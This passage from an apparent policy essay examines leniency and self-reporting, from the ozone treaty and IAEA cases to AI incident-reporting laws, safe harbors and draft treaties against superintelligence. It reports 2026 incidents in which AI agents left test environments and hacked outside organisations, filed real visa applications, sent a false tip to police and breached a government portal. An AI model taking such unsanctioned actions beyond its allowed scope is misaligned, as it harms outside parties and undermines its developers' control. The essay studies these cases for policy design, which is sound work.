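These are good reasons for the Board to want discretion, but discretion makes it harder for a government to predict how it will be treated if it confesses. Jenkins concedes that the Board doesn't fully explain its decisions, so governments can disagree about what the precedents mean. He also accepts that a formal finding against South Korea would have been useful, because it would have made clear that the Board reports doubtful cases too. Carlson's guidelines look like a sensible compromise if they specify how the Board will treat a government that comes forward. The European Commission's first leniency program had a similar problem, because confessors learned the size of their reward only at the end.

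### The ozone treaty's route for states that can't comply

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its written non-compliance procedure includes a part for states that want to report themselves.

Under paragraph 4 of UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a state that concludes it can't fully comply "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts" can write to the treaty's secretariat, and should explain what has gone wrong. The secretariat passes the letter to an Implementation Committee of ten member states, which looks for an "amicable solution" and must protect any information it receives in confidence. The state can take part in the discussion of its case but not in writing the recommendations. The treaty's members then decide together what to do, and can offer help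 as well as demand action.

A state that doesn't report its own breach may still end up before the Committee. Other members can report it if they have supporting evidence, and the secretariat can ask questions if it notices a possible breach while preparing its own reports. Members also have to report data on the chemicals, so a state could hide a missed target only by omitting or falsifying its data.

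According to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996), the procedure began in interim form in 1990, but no state used it to make a formal submission until 1995. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, which were all moving away from communist economies, then warned at the same time that they would soon breach limits that had begun to take full effect the year before. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine faced the hardest task because they needed expensive projects to comply.

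The Committee responded by looking for ways to bring them into compliance. The Protocol's fund serves developing countries, so these states couldn't use it. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, agreed to pay instead, but only if the Committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The Committee would then review each country's progress regularly. Victor wrote in May 1996, before anyone could know whether the plans would work.

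This arrangement gave the five states a reason to confess by offering help with the cost of returning to compliance, which most leniency programs don't do. A company that reports a missing filter to EPA, for example, usually has to pay for a new one itself. The danger is that other states might neglect their own targets in the hope of being paid to meet them later. Tying the money to an approved plan and regular reviews reduces that risk, though a state could still exaggerate how much help it needed.

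Countries that failed to report their initial data could also lose support from the Protocol's fund. By the end of 1995, the treaty's institutions had made this threat only to Mauritania, and it got results almost immediately. The Committee had less influence when it could only ask questions. It invited 16 states that had persistently failed to report data to explain themselves. Four didn't cooperate, while half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent them shortly before.

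States still use the self-reporting route. In 2025, Israel reported that its 2024 consumption of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, had far exceeded its limit. UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* records that the Committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance. The case was still on the Committee's agenda in 2026, according to UNEP.

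The ozone procedure suits breaches by countries that have tried to comply and pose no military threat to their neighbors, such as a country that can't afford to replace its refrigerants. A government that has secretly enriched uranium can't claim to have made its best efforts to comply, so a clause like paragraph 4 would not cover it. Its confession may also alarm its rivals and lead other countries to impose sanctions on their own. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the follow-on costs of confessing are much higher than they are for an ozone breach.

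### Promised in advance or granted afterwards

The IAEA's statute did not guarantee lenient treatment to governments that reported themselves. When Romania came forward, the Board had made only one finding of non-compliance under the NPT, against Iraq in 1991, so Romania had no record of leniency to rely on. By 2003 Libya had Romania's treatment as a precedent, and the Board used nearly the same words in both cases. But a precedent gives governments much less assurance than a rule would, because the Board can always decide that the next case is different.

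The Romanian and South Korean cases don't show that leniency led to either confession, because a government can't be motivated by leniency it doesn't expect. Romania's leaders had reason to separate themselves from the old regime, and South Korea had to make a declaration while inspectors were asking about its laboratories. Both might well have confessed even if the Board had been known for severity. Their lenient treatment could still encourage other governments to confess.

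Libya is better evidence that a promise can work, because its leaders already expected to gain when they made their announcement. But they negotiated those gains in private with governments that had a lot to offer, so another country could not assume it would get the same deal. The goodwill didn't last either. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up the weapons. NATO intervened because of the civil war rather than the old weapons program, but a ruler considering disarmament may not be reassured by that.

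Iran was also promised leniency in advance, but it confessed only in part. Britain, France and Germany offered to hold off its referral to the Security Council before inspectors could check whether its disclosures were complete. Antitrust authorities deal with this problem by keeping immunity conditional until they finish investigating. The IAEA's Board later took a similar approach to Libya, keeping its case open until 2008 while inspectors checked its account.

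The Montreal Protocol comes closest to a standing leniency program. States know in advance that the Committee will hear their case and look for an amicable solution, though they may still face stronger measures. No state reported itself in the first five years. The five states came forward when the limits on the chemicals began to bind and compliance was about to become expensive. States may not use such a procedure for years, until they have something to confess and a practical reason to want help.

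## What protection do AI developers have if they report an incident?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

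OpenAI had no leniency program to apply to, and it may not have faced a penalty anyway. American computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), and nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An exporter that confesses to an illegal shipment usually knows which rule it broke, whereas an AI developer that reports an incident may not have broken any. Reporting can still lead to investigations, lawsuits and lost customers.

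### Europe's duty to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

The deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the law. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists them:

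- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights

The first report only has to contain what the developer knows at the time. The developer then sends an update every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report that analyzes the causes.

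The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The statement also gives developers much less protection than American pilots get, because the Commission has not promised to ignore the report when deciding whether to investigate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, protects business secrets but lets officials disclose and use information they need to prove an infringement.

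The rules on fines don't mention self-reporting either. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, when a developer of general-purpose models breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. A developer that signed the Code and reported on time might get some credit, but it can't know how much.

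National authorities, which fine other kinds of AI companies, use a longer list of factors in Article 99. The part reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes the number of people affected and any fines the company has already paid for the same infringement. Another factor is whether the company itself notified the authorities. A company selling hiring software could therefore cite its own report as a reason for a lower fine, but the developer of the model inside that software has no such provision. The omission is odd, since the Commission's cartel officials give full immunity to the first company that confesses.

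Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious property damage. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

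OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

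The AI Office would probably have asked questions even if OpenAI had told it nothing, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. But a developer with an incident that nobody else has noticed may conclude that reporting it voluntarily would lead to an investigation.

### A narrow duty in the American states

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws also require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. A developer that sees alarming behavior in a test, with no data breach and no effect on investors, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

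California's SB 53, the main state law already in force, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, which gives developers some confidentiality but doesn't protect them from lawsuits or other regulators.

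New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

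It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach meets every part of that definition. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone investigates. The duty to report therefore depends on information that reporting is supposed to produce. Even when the duty applies, the developer has to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

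*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found on reporting and three related subjects were in binding law. Where reporting is only recommended, a developer that doesn't report an incident probably has little to fear from the authorities.

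### What a fine for silence can achieve

A duty to report can make disclosure worthwhile even without leniency, because it adds a fine to the cost of getting caught. Suppose a developer has broken no other rule. If it reports the incident, it pays only the follow-on costs, L. If it stays silent, it faces a probability p of paying both L and a fine f for failing to report. It will report if

L ≤ p(f + L)

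which is the same as L ≤ pf/(1 − p). With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 20 percent chance of detection, the developer will report only if the follow-on costs are $250,000 or less. A single lawsuit could easily cost more than that. At a 90 percent chance of detection the limit rises to $9 million.

Fines in Europe can be much larger. A developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, so at a 20 percent chance of detection it should report if the follow-on costs are below €75 million. Both calculations assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine and that the incident clearly falls under the law. If the developer's lawyers think there is only an even chance that the law applies, the limits on follow-on costs fall by half. Vague definitions therefore weaken the duty to report most in unusual incidents, which regulators probably most need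 to hear about.

### What happened to companies that disclosed

Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026, with or without a duty to do so.

| Incident | Who disclosed it, and when | Who was told | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 | The public and the EU's AI Office | An outside investigation and an EU investigation |
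| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, a month after discovering it | The Australian government, through a general public inbox | Public criticism and an apology from OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model entered three organizations' systems | Anthropic, in July | The public and the EU's AI Office | An EU investigation |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google, after nearly two months, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked | The public | No known penalty |
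| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | Anthropic, on October 8 | The State Department, then the public | A White House statement that reporting is mandatory |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic, in early October | The police, then the public | Police criticism of the delay |

No regulator appears to have fined a developer over any of these incidents. In two of them, the developer was already under outside pressure to disclose before it spoke publicly. Hugging Face had announced its own breach, and a newspaper was already asking Google about Gemini.

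The visa case is closer to a voluntary self-disclosure. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the model submitted applications through the real State Department website. It filed one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the applications itself and published an account the next day.

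Anthropic may have had other reasons to be open. It filed for a stock market listing that same month, and a company about to sell shares takes a serious risk if it hides a known problem from investors.

The cases also show two kinds of delay, one in detecting an incident and one in reporting it. In Philadelphia, the model sent the tip in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a reward for prompt reporting would have made little difference, although better monitoring might have.

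In Australia, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told the government. It later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The US export control agency gives credit from the date of a short first notice, and a similar rule for AI developers would remove one reason to wait. The European Code's incomplete first report serves a similar purpose.

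These cases can't show how many developers stayed silent. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have linked further incidents to OpenAI agents. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies and government testers as well as from developers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute alone recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten test runs. Such events are therefore probably more common than the well-known cases suggest.

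### The White House's offer

At the end of September 2026, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and signed a nonbinding accord with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force declared reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that failed to comply. A week later it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

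*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that at a closed meeting on November 12, task force officials recommended that agencies ease their policies on cyber liability so that AI companies would report critical incidents. They urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. They also said that existing standards for taking action after cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from one unnamed administration official, and the task force does not appear to have published the recommendation.

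EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on the same meeting, describes possible protection for a different group, operators in banking, energy and emergency services. It says officials discussed how these operators could report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how developers should report safety incidents, but adopted no rule and created no new legal protection.

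The two accounts may describe different parts of one meeting, but the difference matters because it is harder to justify protecting a developer whose model carried out an attack than a bank that suffered one. The bank is a victim, and few people would object to protecting it when it asks for help, but the developer may have been careless.

Such a recommendation has little legal force. Agencies can decide not to pursue a company, but they can't stop a hacked business from suing, and they can't bind state attorneys general or the European Commission. It is also unclear whether the 12 months would cover incidents that companies report in that period or only penalties that agencies would otherwise have imposed during it. Under the second reading, a developer that reports in the eleventh month could still be penalized two months later.

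The known terms also don't limit the benefits to developers that report, which is the most important feature of a leniency program. If agencies were lenient with every developer for a year, those that stayed silent would face lighter penalties too. The October threat and the November offer would make sense together if the task force penalized silence and protected developers that report, but so far it has specified neither the penalty nor the protection.

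The October statement could make one existing reward for self-reporting harder to get. Under the Justice Department's corporate crime policy, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company wasn't already obligated to make it. If prosecutors accepted the task force's claim that reporting is mandatory, a developer that reported a possible crime might lose its best chance of avoiding charges. Prosecutors might instead decide that a White House statement can't create a legal obligation.

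Eastland describes the November recommendation as a turnaround because officials had previously seemed willing to use existing law to punish companies with unsafe products. Days after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had raised the possibility of legal action against AI companies. The commission could argue, for example, that a developer had misled customers by hiding a known weakness.

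The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also shields companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats, but it is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Because it is a law, companies can rely on it more safely than on advice from a task force, though it was not written for models that misbehave by themselves.

The accord may do more to encourage reporting by making incidents harder to hide. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. An auditor who knows about an incident could play part of the role of a cartel partner, but only if the auditor is allowed to tell the government. A company can also ignore the deadline,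 since the accord isn't binding.

In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. This definition is much broader than the one in the state laws and would probably cover the visa applications. Companies can also report near misses.

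Under the voluntary guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter and analyze the causes of each incident. Hoefer warns that a candid report of this kind could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer, because it shows what the company knew and when.

### The aviation model

People who want to protect AI incident reports often point to the US system in which pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the pilots' names and returns a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA can't use the reports against pilots and waives penalties for those who report promptly. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and the waiver also excludes deliberate violations and conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent to fly.

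These exclusions would apply to some of the AI incidents of 2026 but not others. The visa applications did no apparent harm and Anthropic did not intend them, so similar rules might have covered them if the company had reported soon enough after it should have noticed. The Hugging Face breach was an intrusion into another company's systems, which looks more like an accident, so a strict copy of the aviation rules would exclude it. A program that covered only near misses could still be useful, since research cited by Schwab and colleagues found that neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to report them.

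Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. If a report described a model that filed visa applications, many people in the industry could probably guess whose it was. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine incidents into anonymous reports, which could work for common failures but not for a unique one.

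The ban on using a pilot's report against her could also protect AI developers more than it protects pilots. The FAA can often prove a violation from radar or air traffic recordings, so it gives up little by ignoring the report. An AI regulator may have no evidence except the developer's own logs. If the regulator couldn't use the report or anything derived from it, the developer would in practice have immunity, even if the law promised only to protect the report.

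Pilots also have a stronger personal incentive to avoid accidents than AI developers do. A pilot may die in a crash, so waiving her fine is unlikely to make her careless. When an AI agent leaves its test environment and damages someone else's systems, the owner of those systems bears much of the loss. An AI reporting program therefore needs to preserve more of developers' liability than the aviation system does for pilots.

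### Proposals for a safe harbor

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. It would combine them with stricter rules requiring developers to keep specified data and report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and someone would check that developers made the repairs they promised. Without these conditions, a company that controls all the evidence could win protection by reporting the mildest version of what happened.

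In an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Arnold and Llerena focus on making reporting less burdensome. A developer would send a short notice while still dealing with an urgent incident and a fuller account afterwards. It could report less urgent matters periodically. The law would protect confidential information, and regulators would have powers to investigate. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

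They also see a danger in tying the duty to report to a company's own risk assessments. If the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing fewer of them or doing them badly. Coors faced a similar incentive, since it had reason to regret auditing its brewery.

A safe harbor needs to cover the costs that keep developers silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that an incident would cost a developer 20 in regulatory fines, 40 in lawsuits and 10 in reputational damage if it became known, and that the chance of detection is 30 percent. Staying silent costs 0.3 × 70 = 21 on average. If regulators waive the fine, reporting still costs 50, so the developer stays silent. If the law also bars the report from being used as evidence in court, and this reduces the cost of lawsuits to 5, reporting costs 15 and the developer comes forward. Limiting only regulatory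 liability, as the White House task force recommended, would not be enough in this example.

### The case against shielding developers

The second kind of protection reduces the compensation victims receive. In the example, they would normally recover 40 but would receive only 5 if the developer reported. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it is hard to see why it should give up compensation so that other developers can learn from the incident.

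Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, leniency preserves deterrence only if those who confess still pay about as much as they would have paid on average by staying silent. In the example, a developer that expected to report would pay 15 per incident instead of 21, so it would have less reason to spend money on containing its models. Deterrence could fall much further if the law removed all liability for anything a developer reported.

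Broad protection might also reward reports that developers would have made anyway. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications without any promise of protection. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed outsiders to investigate. But these are large companies that attract a lot of attention, and both expect to keep dealing with governments for years. A smaller developer, or one with a more embarrassing secret, might need more encouragement.

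The strongest objection is that developers could choose to report only minor problems. American companies have used the EPA's audit policy mostly to disclose missing paperwork. AI developers could likewise submit hundreds of harmless test failures to appear cooperative, while keeping quiet about an incident that would lead to a large claim. GovAI's independent investigations would help only with incidents that someone reports.

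A reasonable compromise would be to waive fines and punitive damages for developers that report promptly, while requiring them to compensate anyone their models harm. American antitrust law similarly makes a successful leniency applicant pay for the actual damage from its own sales, instead of three times the damage from the whole cartel's sales. But having to pay compensation might still deter a developer from reporting, in which case only a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty for not reporting would help.

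American developers currently face little liability, so a safe harbor would offer them little protection. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others, and most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. That could change. According to Merken and Scarcella, one federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators are also considering a duty of care, which would require developers to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. If Congress created this duty, an incident report could be used as evidence that a developer had broken it, so developers would gain much more from a promise of leniency.

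## What penalties and checks could an international AI agreement have?

American developers would gain little from a safe harbor while they face little liability, and much the same is true of countries. Leniency reduces a penalty that the offender expects, so a promise of leniency gives a government no reason to confess if the agreement has no penalties or if nobody could find a violation.

If an agreement has no penalties, a country that confesses to a violation would still face consequences such as embarrassment and the suspicion of rivals, and other countries would have no penalty to waive to make up for them.

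### What binds countries now

The main international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. It opened for signature in September 2024 but won't take effect until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, which isn't a member, ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed the EU as the only one of the 21 signatories to have done so (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

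Once the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) is in force, each member country will have to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it is applying the rules. The members will meet to discuss problems and make recommendations. Countries that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. Each country must also have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. The treaty sets no penalty for a country that breaks the rules and creates no international inspectors.

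The treaty also leaves out much of what a government would be most tempted to hide. It doesn't cover national defense, and countries don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Countries must still share useful information about significant AI risks, including those found in research, but only "as appropriate". A government could report a laboratory incident under this provision, but it would face no penalty for keeping quiet.

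### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
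- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The plan mentions no penalties. Details may follow, since Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But G20 agreements are not normally legally binding, so any penalty for hiding an incident would probably have to come from national law. The EU and a few American states already have reporting laws that could provide such a penalty. Britain has no dedicated AI law and intends to seek international agreement before introducing one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

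The same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and raise fines for companies that cut corners. The government evidently considers penalties useful when the victim of an attack is a hospital or a power company. The compact would encourage self-reporting most through independent checks, because they would raise the chance that someone else discovers an incident first.

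### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that believes superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

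The draft limits how much computing power anyone can use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It also limits how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored buildings, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
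| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Linking chips with more power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum.

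Limits on computing power would not be enough, because each year better methods let developers train an equally capable model with about a third of the computing needed the year before. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips and into ways of training models outside monitored facilities. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country would have to punish researchers who break the ban, with penalties severe enough to deter others.

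To verify compliance, countries would declare their large chip clusters within 120 days and let inspectors in. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure a building's power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory to the data center. Officials would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

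Under the draft, any country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which would have 24 hours to grant access. Each country would accept at most 20 such inspections a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself. Each would still watch the other with satellites and spies, which the draft expressly permits.

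A country that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. The other members could then disrupt or slow its work, and might disable its chips if it persisted. The draft doesn't specify which violation would bring which response, so a government that wanted to confess couldn't estimate its penalty or judge what a discount would be worth.

### What happens to someone who reports

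The draft protects whistleblowers more thoroughly than it protects governments or companies that report themselves. Employees, contractors, officials and others acting in good faith could report violations anonymously. Countries would have to forbid retaliation against them, including dismissal, prosecution and violence, and offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements couldn't stop them from speaking, and a country that mistreated them would violate the treaty. Of these protections, the ban on retaliatory prosecution comes closest to leniency, but it is unclear whether it would protect a researcher who had helped carry out the violation.

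A government that discovered an illegal training run would have to halt it and report it to the coalition's technical body. None of the articles on training, chips, research or inspections offers a lighter response for doing so. An honest report could even be dangerous. Under the treaty's definitions, the coalition would assume that any unauthorized work above the limits was an attempt to create superintelligence, so a government that reported a company's careless mistake would be supplying evidence of the most serious offence in the treaty. The draft's dispute process, which is meant to avoid unnecessary action against members, might give such a government a chance to explain.

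Researchers could also come across a forbidden technique by accident, for example while working on a permitted medical model. The draft would require each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", and to share the reports with the coalition. This is sensible, since a researcher who has found something dangerous needs a way to report it without publishing it. But the agency that runs the channel would also punish illegal research, and the draft doesn't bar it from using a report against its author. American pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator to avoid this problem.

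An online version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, has the same channel and the same gap. It differs mainly in making an international agency responsible for interviews and embedded auditors, which the 2025 paper assigns to the United States and China. Researchers in other countries might find the international agency easier to trust.

### Other treaty proposals

Some proposals would stop AI development, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would allow development above a computing threshold under close oversight. Auditors would examine each model and its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

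A pause could be expensive for a developer even though it isn't meant as a punishment. It would depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on whether anyone had broken a rule. A developer that reported an alarming test result might therefore bring a pause on itself, while one that hid the result could keep working unless the auditors noticed. The auditors might well miss it because, as Scholefield and colleagues explain, nobody yet knows how to design reliable and comprehensive safety tests, and small changes in a test's wording can alter its results.

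Tolga Bilge's proposal, which they also review, sets several compute thresholds. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold in their review is 10²¹ FLOP, and the highest initial threshold for an international agreement is 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous work but is harder to enforce. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100 chips could reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day.

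### What inspectors could find

Very large data centers are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 H100s, but are much less confident about smaller ones. The table combines their judgments with the time each cluster would need to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. The times extend their estimate for 16 chips, which assumes the chips run at half their maximum speed.

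| H100s in a hidden cluster | How easily others could find it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Probably with difficulty | About 4 months |
| 16 | No declaration required | About 2 years |

The hundred chips in the fourth row would have cost about $3 million in 2025, which many companies could afford. If research continued to reduce the compute needed for training despite the ban, the same chips could train an equally capable model in little more than a month after one year of progress, and in about two weeks after two years. Sales records, technicians and whistleblowers might still reveal such a project, but a government that wanted to help hide it could interfere with the records and the technicians.

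Inspectors would have even less chance of finding research that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed. They suggest monitoring people instead of chips. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. That is a manageable number to interview, but anyone breaking the law would have a reason to lie.

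The checks would probably also miss most internal incidents, because they are designed to find forbidden training, and running an existing model would normally be legal. For example, when Anthropic's model filed visa applications in 2026, it was using a website, and the chips' power consumption would not have revealed which one. An inspector would have needed the company's logs and a reason to read them.

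Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence by doing research themselves. That judgment dated quickly, and by November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office was warning that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. An agreement made now would have to monitor what existing models do as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that the first would be much harder to check.

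These differences affect how useful leniency could be. In the reporting model described earlier, suppose the penalty is 100 and a government that confesses pays none of it. If the chance of detection is 90 percent, the government should confess even if its follow-on costs are as high as 900, but inspectors would probably have found the violation anyway. If the chance is 30 percent, confessing makes sense only if those costs are below about 43, and at 5 percent the limit falls to about 5. Leniency therefore looks most promising for medium-sized violations, such as a hidden cluster of several hundred chips, and least promising for small experiments and internal incidents.

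### Heavy penalties and reluctant members

A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but it may keep countries from joining. Even a government that means to follow the rules risks a penalty, because inspectors could mistake permitted work for prohibited training, or a company could break the rules without the government's knowledge.
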